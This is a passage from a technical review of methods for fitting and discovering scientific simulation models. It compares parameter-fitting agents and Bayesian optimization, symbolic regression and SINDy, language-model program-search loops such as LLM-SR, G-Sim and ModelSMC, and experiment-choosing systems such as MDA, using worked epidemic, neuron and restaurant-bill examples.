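Chen and colleagues built 200 test cases from five published sets of battery parameters. They changed several parameters together in half the cases, as might happen in manufacturing, and made a large change to just one parameter in the other half. The agent started from the published values and had to reproduce the altered battery's curves. They mainly compared it with Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical approximation of how the error depends on the parameters and uses it to choose the next run. An evolutionary method called CMA-ES generally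 failed to converge. The table gives the average percentage error in the curves for each published set.

| Parameter set | Agent, several changes | Bayesian optimization, several changes | Agent, one large change | Bayesian optimization, one large change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen2020 | 12.6% | 212.0% | 23.4% | 159.4% |
| ORegan2022 | 34.2% | 81.7% | 19.4% | 84.6% |
| Ecker2015 | 0.8% | 27.4% | 27.9% | 137.3% |
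| Prada2013 | 6.0% | 56.3% | 59.1% | 17.1% |
| Marquis2019 | 1.3% | 13.5% | 48.3% | 8.4% |

The agent had the lower error in eight of the ten comparisons, and Bayesian optimization was clearly better in the other two. For those two, Chen and colleagues report that the published values had average errors of 151% and 108%, much like those for the other three batteries. These figures do not support their suggestion that the published values were already close to the target and left little to improve.

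The percentages also exaggerate the agent's lead. On Chen2020 with several changes, Bayesian optimization had an average error of 159%, higher than that of the unchanged published values, which suggests that a few very bad cases dominate the average. The root-mean-square error does not divide by the true value, so it doesn't become huge when that value is near zero. By this measure, Bayesian optimization cut the error on the same cases from 5.5 to 2.5, and the agent cut it to 1.2. On ORegan2022 with several changes, Bayesian optimization was slightly ahead.

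It may not have been the strongest competitor either. The main comparison leaves out differential evolution, a simple evolutionary search that used only a single error score and reached an error of 1.0% on one Chen2020 case.

The memory contributed most to the agent's performance. In a smaller test with the open language model Qwen2.5-32B, the average error over eight cases was 3.3%. It doubled to 6.6% when the agent received only a single error score, and rose to 32.9% without the memory. The language model matters too. A version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters had an error of 30.1% even with everything else in place. Today's language models are much stronger than o3, which dates from 2025, so a current agent would probably do better.

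Chen and colleagues also tried seven tasks with data from real batteries, where the o3 agent's total error was 3.5% and Bayesian optimization failed to converge. In another case the agents failed as well, because the starting values made the simulator crash during fast charging. Only one of the first 20 trial runs finished, so the agents had almost no feedback to learn from.

### A distribution or a single setting

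NPE-PFN returns a distribution over all the parameters, while Battery-Sim-Agent returns one set of values, with a written reason for each change it made. If an agent of this kind fitted the restaurant bill, it might stop at 30 and 40 euros because they matched the total. It could add a sensible explanation, perhaps that one diner had ordered wine. But 40 and 30 would fit equally well, and the agent could explain them just as sensibly.

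Chen and colleagues checked 50 of the battery cases and found that, in every one, the parameters became more accurate as the match to the curves improved. This is encouraging, but the agent started with most parameters already at their true values, which would not be possible with a real battery. The test also did not cover distant settings that might match the curves equally well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't resolve non-identifiability when the measurements are too limited. Running the agent several times would not give a posterior, because the spread of the answers would depend on how it searches as well as on the data.

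The distribution is the better choice when a conclusion depends on how well the data determine the parameters, as with the school closures. NPE-PFN suits such problems if the data can be reduced to a few hundred numbers or fewer and simulations take a lot of computation. A network trained for the purpose is usually still preferable when a very large number of simulations is available or when raw recordings need compressing.

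An agent makes more sense when an engineer needs one parameter setting that works, for example to predict how a particular battery will behave under conditions close to those already measured. The agent can use knowledge that is hard to put into an error score, such as what a misplaced plateau implies about an electrode, and the engineer can read its reasons and reject a bad one. Battery-Sim-Agent used about 100 simulations per case, and with the same number the sequential version of NPE-PFN came close to the correct posterior for a small SIR model, so the number of simulations does not decide which method to use.

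A scientist could also combine the two. An agent could find a setting at which the simulation runs without crashing, and the scientist could then simulate around it and estimate a posterior. The prior would have to remain the one chosen before the agent saw the data. If the scientist narrowed it around the agent's answer, the same measurements would count twice, and the posterior would look more certain than the data justify.

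## Searching for a model's structure, from equation libraries to language models

Every fitting method needs a structure to fit. When no parameter values match the data, the structure has to change. Macke and colleagues discuss this step under the heading "The bill, one level up". Several structures can fit the same data, just as a bill can be split in many ways that add up to the same total.

Structures are harder to search than parameters because they can't be adjusted in small steps and there are too many to try them all. The right-hand side of the SIR equation for the infected, βSI/N − γI, joins six symbols with five operations. If each symbol can be S, I, R, N or an adjustable constant, and each operation can be addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, there are 672 million ways to write a formula of this size. One more operation raises the number to 42 billion. Some of these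 are the same formula written differently, and most of the rest make no sense for an epidemic because, for instance, they divide by zero or make people fall ill when nobody is infected. Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues note in *LLM-SR* (2024) that finding the best formula is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case. Simulators can also contain loops, conditions and random events, which makes their possible structures practically unlimited.

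### Evolving formulas

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a table of measurements. The traditional method is genetic programming, which Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used in 2009 to look for physical laws in experimental data. The program stores each formula as a tree. For βSI/N − γI, the minus sign is at the top, with one branch for new infections and another for recoveries. The program starts with random trees, measures how well each one fits, and keeps the better ones. It then makes new trees from these by replacing part of a tree at random or swapping branches between two trees. After many generations, it returns the best formula it has found.

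The scientist supplies only the data and a list of allowed operations, so the method can find a formula that nobody expected. But it changes formulas without regard to what the symbols mean. For example, replacing the multiplication between S and I with an addition gives β(S + I)/N, which would start an epidemic in a healthy population. An epidemiologist would reject this formula at a glance, but the program has to test it against data, and may keep it if the data don't include a healthy population.

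### Choosing terms from a library

In *Discovering governing equations from data*, Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) narrowed the search with a method now known as SINDy. The scientist lists candidate terms in advance, and the method looks for the fewest that reproduce how fast the system changes. It assumes that only a few terms matter, which is true of many physical systems.

Take an SIR outbreak with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, and write s and i for the susceptible and infected shares of the population. These are four moments from its early phase:

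| Susceptible, s | Infected, i | Daily rise in i (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.99% | 0.190 |
| 95% | 2.44% | 0.438 |
| 92% | 3.83% | 0.644 |
| 90% | 4.73% | 0.757 |

Suppose the library contains i, i² and si. The method then has to find the coefficients in

di/dt = c₁i + c₂i² + c₃si

With exact data, the best fit is c₁ = −0.2, c₂ = 0 and c₃ = 0.4, which is the SIR equation with the correct rates. With noisy data, every term would get a nonzero coefficient, so sparse regression removes the terms that contribute little and refits the rest.

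Now suppose the scientist left si out of the library. The best fit is then

di/dt ≈ 0.201i − 0.867i²

This equation, a respectable model known as logistic growth, matches all four daily rises to within 0.3%. But it predicts that the infected share will climb to 23% and stay there, whereas the real outbreak peaks at 15% and dies out. Nothing in the fit indicates this. Real case counts are rarely accurate to 0.3%, so the method could choose the wrong equation even with si in the library. The preference for few terms doesn't help, because both equations have two.

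Later data would expose the error. The infected share grows by 16% a day when it reaches 4.7% on the way up, but shrinks by about 10% a day when it returns to that level after the peak. No equation in i alone can produce both rates. The scientist would know that the library lacked something, but not what. In practice, the first column of the table would probably be missing too. As Guan, Datta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLMs Ready for Neural-integrated Mechanistic Modeling?*, surveillance systems report infections, not how many people are still susceptible.

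### Probabilities for combinations of parts

Genetic programming and SINDy usually return a formula without estimating how probable the alternatives are. Schröder and Macke developed a method that estimates these probabilities. It builds models from larger parts than symbolic regression does, such as a particular ion channel. They compare these parts to molecules and those of symbolic regression to atoms. Experts supply the parts and arrange them in a graph. A random walk through the graph collects the parts of one model M, and the weights on the connections can favour simple models or make two parts unlikely to occur together. For each model, the program draws parameters θ from their priors and runs a simulation.

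Neural networks then train on the results with the penalty

−log q(M|x) − log q(θ|M, x)

This is neural posterior estimation (NPE) with the model's structure treated as unknown, along with its parameters. After training, the networks can take any new data set and almost instantly give the probability of each combination of parts and of its parameter values.

One test used curves made from two linear terms, a quadratic, a sine wave and two kinds of noise. The linear terms were identical except for their prior probabilities, so they could not be told apart using any data. The networks were trained on simulations from half a million draws, with a tenth held back for validation, and closely matched a reference posterior. Their estimates also showed a strong negative correlation between the two slopes, similar to the one between the diners' shares.

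The method can only combine the parts it has. With 20 optional parts it could choose among more than a million models, but it could not find an ion channel that the experts forgot, just as the search in the epidemic example could not find si. Somebody also has to write the code that turns any permitted combination into a working simulator.

### Language models that write candidates

A language model can propose a model component that nobody has listed in advance, because it has learned from scientific papers and code. If the prompt describes the data as counts from an epidemic, the language model may write an SIR model on the first attempt. If the simulated peak then comes too early, it may add a group of people who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on. It can write the model as an ordinary program, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of operations.

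Researchers usually use this ability in a loop. The language model proposes a program, a computer runs and scores it, and the result goes into the prompt for the next proposal. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in 2024, applied such a loop to open problems in mathematics, scoring each program by how well it did on the problem. It kept many programs in separate populations, called islands, so that one early success could not take over the search.

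LLM-SR adapted this approach to scientific equations. Shojaee and colleagues have the language model write a skeleton, a program with placeholders where the numbers should go. A conventional optimizer fits the numbers, and the score is the negative of the mean squared error. Each prompt includes a description of the problem and two earlier programs, and the language model returns four new ones. To choose the examples, LLM-SR picks an island at random and then a cluster of programs with similar scores. The probability of choosing a cluster with average score s is proportional to

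e^(s/τ)

With a small τ, it nearly always picks the best cluster, while a larger τ gives weaker programs a better chance. Within the chosen cluster, it favours short programs.

Shojaee and colleagues tested LLM-SR with GPT-3.5 and the open language model Mixtral on two invented oscillators, an altered model of bacterial growth, and measurements of aluminium under strain. LLM-SR ran for about 2,500 rounds, compared with more than two million for the conventional search methods. On bacterial growth outside the range of the training data, its error was 0.026 with GPT-3.5 and 0.004 with Mixtral, on a scale where always predicting the average scores 1. The best conventional method scored 1.01. On one oscillator outside the training range, however, the best conventional method was more accurate, with an error of 0.0015 compared with 0.029 for LLM-SR with Mixtral.

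The researchers also tested the method on the same oscillator with parts removed. With GPT-3.5, the full version had an error of about 0.0000002 within the training range. The error rose to 0.10 without the rounds of revision, and to 0.38 when the language model had to write the coefficients itself. The language model was good at choosing the form of an equation but poor at guessing its coefficients.

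### Revising one simulator at a time

*G-Sim* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025) extended the loop to simulators with chance events and hidden quantities. A language model receives a description of the system and writes a simulator made of linked modules, such as patient arrivals, bed allocation and discharges for a hospital. The parameters are then estimated either by an evolutionary search for the single best setting or by NPE.

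G-Sim compares the simulator's output with held-out data and checks for broken rules, such as more patients than beds. The language model receives the findings as text, which might describe an overestimate of intensive-care occupancy at weekends and suggest an arrival rate that varies over time. It then uses this text and its earlier attempts to write one revised structure per round, for up to about 16 rounds. LLM-SR also uses earlier attempts, but its language model is given past programs instead of a written diagnosis.

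The team tested G-Sim on data from three simulators they had written by hand. The scores below are Wasserstein distances, which measure how far one set of simulated outcomes would have to move to match another. Lower is better, and each figure is an average over five runs.

| Method | Epidemic | Supply chain | Hospital beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming | 63.6 | 30.7 | 231 |
| SINDy | 23.9 | 18.2 | 199 |
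| Transformer (black-box neural network) | 3.30 | 2.29 | 199 |
| Language model's first program, not fitted | 1.17 | 2.63 | 102 |
| First program, fitted | 0.47 | 9.89 | 103 |
| G-Sim with evolutionary search | 0.41 | 1.55 | 101 |
| G-Sim with NPE | 0.35 | 1.22 | 5.24 |

On the epidemic task, the language model's first program beat every conventional method even before it was fitted to data, probably because the task was a variant of SIR, a standard textbook model. Revising the program's structure improved little on simply fitting it. On the supply chain task, G-Sim's results varied so much between runs that its lead over the transformer is uncertain. On the hospital task, G-Sim did no better than the first unfitted program when it used evolutionary search, but far better when it used NPE. This suggests that a poor fit can make a good structure look bad, in which case the loop may revise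 the structure when the problem is the fit.

G-Sim's simulators could also predict the effects of interventions. Holt and colleagues multiplied the infection rate by a factor between 0.05 and 0.3 to impose lockdowns that were absent from the training data, and the predicted curves stayed close to the true ones.

### Recall, and the cost of following one path

Familiar test problems make language models look better at discovery than they are. LLM-SR reached low errors on well-known physics equations in fewer than 20 rounds, which its developers took as a sign of memorisation. For *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore built 239 problems that are harder to recall, by rearranging known equations into unusual forms or adding invented terms to familiar ones. The best system found the correct form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations, and the best result on those with invented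 terms was 28.1%. These scores come from GPT-4o-mini and two other language models of that generation, so current models would probably do better. Still, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls equation discovery by language models "far from solved", partly because the standard tests contain so many famous equations.

When a method keeps revising a single model, an early mistake can carry over into every later version. Guan and colleagues studied this with HDTwinGen, an earlier method that works this way, and found that on average only 73% of its programs ran without an error. Their alternative, NIMMGen, branches into a tree of candidates and makes one small change at a time, and 84% to 99% of its programs ran. When the language model had to write the mechanistic part of a forecasting model for antibiotic-resistant infections in Virginia, NIMMGen cut the error from 93 to 34. For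 COVID-19 in Bogotá, the error fell only from 339 to 325, well within the variation between runs. NIMMGen differs from HDTwinGen in both branching and edit size, so the comparison does not show how much the branching helped.

### A search without a stated target

Wahl and colleagues make the more basic criticism that builders define most of these loops by prompts, agent roles and rules of interaction, without saying which probability distribution over models the search is meant to produce. This omission makes failures hard to diagnose, leaves no basis for proving that the search converges, and makes it hard to reason about which components the search needs.

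The programs that survive an LLM-SR search depend partly on the number of islands, the preference for short programs and τ. So if nine out of ten survivors contain the term si, that does not mean the term has a 90% probability of being right. G-Sim can calculate a posterior for the parameters of its current simulator, but Holt and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out uncertainty about the structure.

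The builders could reply that a heuristic's results justify it. Hodgkin and Huxley had no proof that their way of working would lead to the right equations. LLM-SR's developers found out which components mattered by removing them, without a theory. In Wahl and colleagues' own tests, heuristic loops fitted the data about as well as ModelSMC, including one loop that kept a single candidate.

This is a good defence when others can check the result without knowing how the search reached it, as with a mathematical construction or a forecast. It is weaker when the result is supposed to be a mechanism. In *LLM-Guided ODE Discovery and Parameter Inference from Small-Cohort Aggregate Data*, Yang, Karakioulaki and colleagues (2026) modelled a rare skin disease from 231 observations of 46 patients. Competing methods with access to the individual records predicted the data better than theirs, but produced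 structures that the researchers judged implausible.

In the early weeks of the outbreak, a loop that ranks equations by error could likewise return logistic growth because of a little noise in the case counts. The epidemiologist would not learn that SIR fitted almost equally well and predicted a different outcome. A posterior over models would show both models, and ModelSMC uses the same kind of loop to estimate that posterior.

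## Model building as inference over programs

Fitting a simulator gives p(θ|x), the probability of each parameter setting given the data. ModelSMC estimates p(m|x), where m is a whole simulator program. For the early outbreak, p(m|x) might be 60% for SIR, 35% for logistic growth and 5% for all other models combined. By Bayes' rule, p(m|x) is proportional to the marginal likelihood p(x|m) times the prior p(m).

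Wahl and colleagues take the prior p(m) to be the probability that the language model would write program m from a description of the task, without having seen the data. This prior has no formula, but asking the language model for a program draws a sample from it. The other factor, the marginal likelihood, also has no formula and has to come from simulator runs.

### The marginal likelihood

Take two structures for the restaurant bill. In one, the diners order separately, as before, which predicts a reading with a mean of 60 euros and a variance of 200 + 4 = 204. In the other, the restaurant serves only a set menu at 34 euros, so the predicted reading has a mean of 68 and a variance of 4, all of it from the smudge. The marginal likelihood is the probability density that each prediction gives to the actual reading of 70:

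separate orders: e^(−10²/(2·204)) / √(2π·204) ≈ 0.022

set menu: e^(−2²/(2·4)) / √(2π·4) ≈ 0.121

The receipt is about 5.5 times as probable under the set menu as under the other structure. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor. If the two structures were equally probable beforehand, the set menu now has a probability of 85%. If the friend thought that only one restaurant in ten had a set menu, the probability is now 38%.

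Judging the structures by their best fit would reverse the order. Shares of 30 and 40 euros add up to exactly 70, which gives separate orders a likelihood of 0.199, while the set menu is always off by 2 euros. But with other shares, separate orders could have matched a receipt of 45 or 80 just as well. The structure has to spread its probability over all these receipts, so little is left for 70. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes this as an automatic penalty on extra parameters and wide priors, often called Bayesian Occam's razor. The set menu's specific prediction could also have counted against it, since a reading of 73 would have favoured separate orders by two to one, and a reading of 50 would have practically ruled out the set menu.

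The penalty depends on the parameter priors as well as the structure. If the friend had given each share a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10, separate orders could still match the receipt perfectly, but the Bayes factor against them would rise from 5.5 to 9.2. In ModelSMC the scientist sets these priors, and may unintentionally lower a program's score by widening them out of caution. Mishra-Sharma instead has the language model write the priors with each program, and treats the pair as one candidate.

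To score a new neuron program, ModelSMC runs it 5,000 times and estimates the likelihood with NLE-PFN, the variant that uses a pretrained network. It then has to average over the parameters. Most settings drawn from the prior would explain the data so badly that they contributed almost nothing, so ModelSMC draws 500 settings from an estimated posterior q(θ|x) and corrects for having done so:

p(x|m) ≈ average of p(x|m,θ) · p(θ)/q(θ|x)

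If q is the exact posterior, Bayes' rule makes this product the same for every θ, which is why a few hundred draws can be enough. The appendix by Wahl and colleagues has the ratio inverted. For separate orders, the printed version would give about 1.05 instead of 0.022 and rank them above the set menu, so anyone rebuilding the method from the paper needs to invert the printed ratio.

When there are several observations, ModelSMC averages over the parameters separately for each one and multiplies the resulting marginal likelihoods. This suits recordings from different neurons, since each cell has its own channel densities, but it is wrong for repeated measurements of the same thing. If two people independently read the smudged total as 70, treating their readings as two separate bills gives odds of 31 to 1 for the set menu. The correct odds are 4.7 to 1, slightly lower than after one reading,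 because a second reading of 70 makes a true total of 68 less plausible.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

The marginal likelihood can score any program, but there are far too many programs to score them all. ModelSMC's search is based on sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that represent a probability distribution by a set of weighted guesses called particles.

The usual application is to track something that changes over time. An epidemiologist who wants to know how many people are infected each day might start with 1,000 guesses, called particles. Every day, a simulator moves each guess forward by one day, and the new case count determines its weight. Occasionally the computer drops low-weight guesses and copies high-weight ones. If the guesses above 500 infections hold 30% of the total weight, the estimated probability of more than 500 infections is 30%. These methods typically use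 between 100 and 100,000 particles.

In ModelSMC, each particle is a program, and a round of revision takes the place of a day. The neuron or epidemic being modelled does not change between rounds, which serve only to find better programs.

### How the loop works

The search begins with one program that the scientist provides. Wahl and colleagues applied ModelSMC mainly to an epidemic, the body's regulation of potassium and recordings from neurons. For the neurons, the starting program is the Hodgkin-Huxley model with its three standard currents. For the epidemic, it is a skeleton in which the number of people in each group never changes. All three applications used a population of 50 programs and 15 rounds.

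A round starts with a check on how evenly the weights are spread. The effective sample size is

ESS = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

The effective sample size equals N when all N programs have the same weight and 1 when a single program has all of it. The computer resamples only if the effective sample size falls below a chosen threshold, drawing a new population from the old one in proportion to the weights.

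Next, in the propagation step, the computer clones each program with probability α, and otherwise the language model writes a revised version. With α = 0.8, about ten of the 50 programs are new in each round, or 150 over a whole run. Clones need no new simulations, so a high α saves a lot of computing.

For a revision, the language model receives the task description and up to three programs from the particle's line of descent, with written feedback on each. It can then compare successive versions and work out which change helped. FunSearch instead chooses its examples by score, regardless of how they are related. After a revision, the language model returns the new code and a summary, at most five lines long, of the causes in the new scientific model.

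The computer then weights every program by its marginal likelihood. Finally, a separate call to the language model produces feedback for later rounds. The model receives the code, the scores and any error messages, and must return a main diagnosis and at most two problems, each with a severity, a location in the code and a suggested repair. A program that crashed can therefore stay in the population with a note on what went wrong, and the language model may fix it later.

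Wahl and colleagues print one such exchange from a neuron run. The starting program reserved four parameters for additional ion channels but did not use them. The language model's feedback noted this and recommended an M-type current, a slow potassium current that makes a neuron fire less often as stimulation continues. The next program included it but fit worse, with the average negative log marginal likelihood per recording rising from about 26 to 28.3 (lower is better). That program still became the parent of the next revision, for which the feedback proposed a second channel. A weak program can survive because ModelSMC discards programs only when it resamples. This delay helps when an improvement takes two changes and the first alone worsens the fit.

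### A round with four candidates

Marginal likelihoods for real data sets are tiny numbers, so programs store their logarithms. Suppose a population consists of four neuron programs:

| Program | Log marginal likelihood | Relative to A | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −256 | 1 | 0.705 |
| B | −257 | e^(−1) ≈ 0.368 | 0.259 |
| C | −259 | e^(−3) ≈ 0.050 | 0.035 |
| D | −264 | e^(−8) ≈ 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

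The relative values add up to 1.418, and dividing each one by this sum gives the weights. Each one-unit difference in the logarithm multiplies the odds by 2.7, so D gets almost no weight even though its score is only 3% lower than A's.

The effective sample size is 1/(0.705² + 0.259² + 0.035² + 0.0002²) ≈ 1.8. This is below the threshold of 2, so the computer resamples. ModelSMC uses systematic resampling, which lays the weights end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picks evenly spaced points. With four programs, the points are 0.25 apart, and the first is a random number below 0.25. If it is 0.10, the points at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.60 fall in A's segment and the point at 0.85 falls in B's. The new population is then A, A, A and B. About 82% of starting points give this result.

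Suppose the computer clones two of the As and B, and the language model turns the third A into a new program, E, with a log marginal likelihood of −255. E gets a weight of 0.53, each A 0.20 and B 0.07. The effective sample size is 2.7, so the next round proceeds without resampling.

ModelSMC also divides the log marginal likelihoods by a temperature τ before computing the weights. With τ = 10, the four original programs would have weights of 0.32, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.15, and ModelSMC would not resample. The weights follow from Bayes' rule only when τ = 1. Wahl and colleagues use this value unless they state otherwise, so the weights in the table are those the algorithm would use.

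### What the scientist supplies

Besides the starting program and the parameter priors, the scientist supplies the range of experimental conditions and a written description of the system, its inputs and outputs, and the task. The scientist may also choose which features of the data to compare. For the neuron, the comparison used seven features of each recording rather than the full trace.

The description can narrow the search considerably. In the neuron experiment, Wahl and colleagues provided two slots for extra channels, with four adjustable parameters between them. Any further channel had to use fixed parameter values. They told the language model to add at most one channel per revision, leave the noise unchanged and edit only marked blocks of the code. They also ruled out channels designed to produce bursts of pulses, because the recordings contain no bursts.

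These instructions are sensible and prevent many wasted simulations, but they are part of p(m), so they also affect the posterior. If no program in the final population has a bursting channel, a neuroscientist learns nothing new about the neuron, because the prompt excluded such channels. The prompt also repeatedly asks for simple models. The marginal likelihood already uses the data to penalise unnecessary flexibility, so the prompt adds a second penalty on complicated programs that doesn't come from the data.

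### The convergence theorem

Wahl and colleagues prove that an idealised version of ModelSMC finds the correct posterior if the population is large enough. Write π(m) for the posterior and let φ be any function that assigns each program a number within fixed limits. Then the weighted average over the population approaches the average under the posterior:

w₁φ(m₁) + … + w_Nφ(m_N) → E_π[φ(m)] as N → ∞

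For example, let φ be 1 for programs in which new infections depend on the number of susceptible people, and 0 for all others. The left side is then the total weight of the programs with this dependence, and the right side is the posterior probability that the dependence exists. The variance of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so using four times as many programs halves the typical error.

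The proof uses importance sampling. Weighting each program by π(m)/q(m) corrects for drawing the programs from a proposal distribution q(m) instead of the posterior, because a program that q produces too often counts for proportionally less. By the law of large numbers, the weighted average converges to the right value as the number of programs grows. Resampling adds some random error, but this shrinks at the same rate.

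The theorem has four assumptions:

- The proposal can generate every program that has a nonzero posterior probability.
- The importance weights have an upper limit.
- Once resampling is done, the revisions of different programs are independent of one another.
- The marginal likelihoods are exact.

ModelSMC estimates marginal likelihoods from a few thousand simulations, so they are not exact. Small errors matter because the weights depend on them exponentially. With ten recordings, an average error of 0.1 per recording, all in the same direction, shifts the total by one unit, enough to bring A and B level. An estimate based on seven features can also, at best, recover the posterior given those features, so two programs that differ only in the exact timing of the pulses might look the same.

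The limit on the weights is hard to verify. Wahl and colleagues say only that their likelihood estimator's finite output encourages it. They also concede that revisions are not strictly independent, because each depends on the particle's history and feedback.

Nobody can check that the language model can propose every plausible program. Wahl and colleagues assume that it covers most models in the scientific literature, along with combinations and moderate extensions of them. If it doesn't, the population converges to the posterior over only the programs that the language model can propose. Suppose SIR is the right model, but the language model can write only logistic growth and never SIR. Logistic growth might then get nearly all the weight, because the weights always add up to one even when every candidate is wrong. Adding particles would only make the wrong answer more stable.

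### Where the data count twice

ModelSMC also leaves out part of the importance weight. For a new program m_k, written after the programs m₁ to m_{k−1}, Wahl and colleagues derive the exact weight as

p(x|m_k) · p(m_k|m₁, …, m_{k−1}) / q(m_k|m₁, …, m_{k−1}, x, feedback)

The numerator of the fraction is the probability that the language model would write this program without seeing any results, and the denominator is the probability that it writes the program after reading the feedback. The two would cancel if feedback had no influence, but feedback is meant to change what the model writes. ModelSMC drops the fraction because nobody can calculate it for a language model, and uses p(x|m_k) alone.

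Suppose the language model would add a group of infected but not yet infectious people to an epidemic model in 20% of its revisions, and that this share rises to 80% after feedback that the simulated peak comes too early. The missing fraction is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 for programs with the group and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for programs without it. If both kinds of program explain the data equally well, the posterior probability of the group should stay at 20%, but ModelSMC would report 80% because it counts the data twice, once in the feedback and once in the weight.

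In this example the missing fraction changes the odds by a factor of 16, or 2.8 units of log marginal likelihood. An error of that size could reverse the order of A and B in the table, which are one unit apart, but it could not put D ahead of A, because D is eight units behind.

Cloning causes another double count. In every round, the published algorithm weights each program, including clones, by its full marginal likelihood, even though resampling has already given good programs extra copies. If the computer resampled a large population of A, B, C and D and then cloned every program, A's share of the weight would rise from 71% to 88% at the next weighting, with no new data.

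Adding fresh programs reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose two candidates have equal prior probabilities and one explains the data twice as well as the other, so its posterior probability should be 67%. If the algorithm resamples in every round and replaces a fifth of the population with random draws from the prior, the better candidate's weight settles at about 90%, even with exact likelihoods and unlimited particles. Wahl and colleagues remark that cloning does not affect their convergence argument. This is true of the sampler in their theorem, whose weights account for how each program arose, but not of ModelSMC's simplified weights.

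Wahl and colleagues mention tempering, a standard remedy, as a possible extension. A tempered sampler raises the likelihood to a power that increases from near 0 to 1 over the rounds. Each round applies only the increase since the previous one, so a program that survives to the end has had the full likelihood applied exactly once. Early rounds also penalize weak programs less. Tempering would fix the problem with clones, but the effect of the feedback would remain.

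### What the theorem is worth

Wahl and colleagues fairly present their theorem as a proof of concept. The theorem describes a sampler that nobody can run with today's language models, and it holds in the limit of infinitely many particles, while ModelSMC uses 50. It doesn't guarantee that a program with a weight of 0.7 has a 70% probability of being right.

Treating model building as inference over programs defines a correct answer against which the practical algorithm can be compared. If the language model cannot propose some programs, the posterior is restricted to the rest. Leaving out the correction fraction biases the result toward whatever is recommended in the feedback.

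Mishra-Sharma, a physicist at Boston University who also works at Anthropic, built a similar loop but makes a more modest claim for it. Mishra-Sharma describes the method as "population-based evolutionary search guided by evidence estimates" rather than a rigorous sequential Monte Carlo sampler, because nobody can calculate how likely the language model was to write a given program. The rounds of revision serve only to improve the pool of candidates. Mishra-Sharma then compares the marginal likelihoods of the programs in the last round, and the resulting probabilities apply only among those programs.

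A scientist could treat the output of ModelSMC the same way, by collecting all the distinct programs from a run, giving each an explicit prior probability and weighting it once. In the example with two candidates, this would give the correct 67%. It would not settle how much weight a family of programs should get. If the pool contained nine slightly different versions of SIR and one of logistic growth, all with the same prior and the same marginal likelihood, SIR would get 90% of the weight only because the language model wrote more versions of it. The scientist could give each family the same prior instead, but would then have to decide when two programs count as the same model. Wahl and colleagues say their method still lacks a measure of similarity between programs.

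## Other systems that build and fit models

In 2026, several other groups published systems similar to ModelSMC. The systems differ in what data they need, how much of the numerical work the language model does, and whether they can collect more data.

### Choosing the next experiment

The methods described so far work with data already collected. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) presents a system, MDA, that also decides which experiment to run next. The scientist supplies a description of the system being studied, a few starting measurements, a range of possible experiments and a budget. MDA keeps a pool of candidate models, fits each one and weights it by how well it explains the data. It then runs the experiment whose result the candidates disagree on most, and refits them. If the leading candidate still predicts badly, a language model sees the data and writes new candidates. This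 is the language model's only role, and conventional numerical programs calculate every parameter, weight and forecast.

The value of information is how much an experiment's result should improve a later decision. Suppose the outbreak has reached the point where 90% of people are still susceptible and 4.73% are infected, and that SIR and logistic growth, with the rates fitted earlier, are equally probable. The epidemiologist can run only one survey, which measures the infected share with a standard error of one percentage point. Without the survey, the epidemiologist has a 50% chance of guessing which model is right.

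| Survey after | SIR predicts | Logistic growth predicts | Chance of picking the right model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 9.5% | 9.5% | 52% |
| 10 days | 14.2% | 15.2% | 70% |
| 20 days | 12.3% | 21.7% | almost 100% |

The survey after 20 days is worth nearly 50 percentage points of accuracy, and the one after five days almost nothing.

MDA aims for the experiment that should most reduce the uncertainty about which structure is right. Calculating this exactly is slow, so in the chemistry tests Murphy used a simpler score for each possible experiment a:

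V(a) = Σ w_m (μ_m(a) − μ̄(a))²

Here w_m is the weight of structure m, μ_m(a) is the result it predicts on average, and μ̄(a) is the weighted average of all the predictions. The scores for the three surveys are about 0.002, 0.28 and 22, which puts them in the right order.

The score can also pick the wrong experiment, because it compares only average predictions. After a receipt of 70 euros, one diner's predicted share is 34 euros if the restaurant serves a set menu, and 34.9 on average if the diners ordered separately. The predictions for a second reading of the smudged total are 68 and 69.8. These are further apart, so the score ranks the second reading above checking that diner's order. But checking the order would almost certainly show whether the restaurant serves a set menu, because separate orders vary by about 7 euros and the set menu doesn't vary. Murphy also tried a score that includes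 the variation within each structure, but found it less numerically stable.

### What MDA found

The largest test, ChemBench, consists of 57 simulated enzyme reactions. The task is to find a formula that predicts the reaction rate from seven quantities the experimenter controls, such as concentrations, temperature and acidity. MDA started with three measurements and chose 22 more, using the language model GPT-5.6 Luna. A run passed if the formula's error under new conditions was below a fixed limit. With 25 measurements, MDA passed 78.4% of 171 runs. LLM-AutoSciLab, a system that combines a language model with evolutionary symbolic regression, passed 15.8%. With 20 measurements, MDA passed 74.9% and LLM-AutoSciLab again passed 15.8%.

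MDA had an advantage because its pool began with nine standard rate laws that were the correct answers to nine of the 57 reactions. But even if it passed all 27 runs on those reactions, it must have passed 74% of the runs on the other reactions. The language model contributed a good deal to MDA's pass rate. After 15 measurements, a version limited to the nine standard laws had a pass rate 33 percentage points lower.

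Choosing the experiments helped too. Murphy compared chosen and random experiments on 12 of the reactions, again with 15 measurements. The size of the benefit depended on how MDA weighted its candidates. One version estimated marginal likelihoods with sequential Monte Carlo, and choosing experiments cut its error to 13% of the level with random ones. The other version used a shortcut, the Bayesian information criterion:

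BIC = N log(RSS/N) + C log N

N is the number of measurements, RSS the sum of the squared errors (scaled by the expected noise) and C the number of parameters. A lower value is better, and with 25 measurements, an extra parameter lowers it only if it reduces the squared error by at least about 12%. In this version, choosing experiments reduced the error to 31% of its level with random experiments. The shortcut still gave better predictions overall, with a third of the error of the fuller calculation when both chose their experiments. The two versions also differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that BIC estimates the marginal likelihood better.

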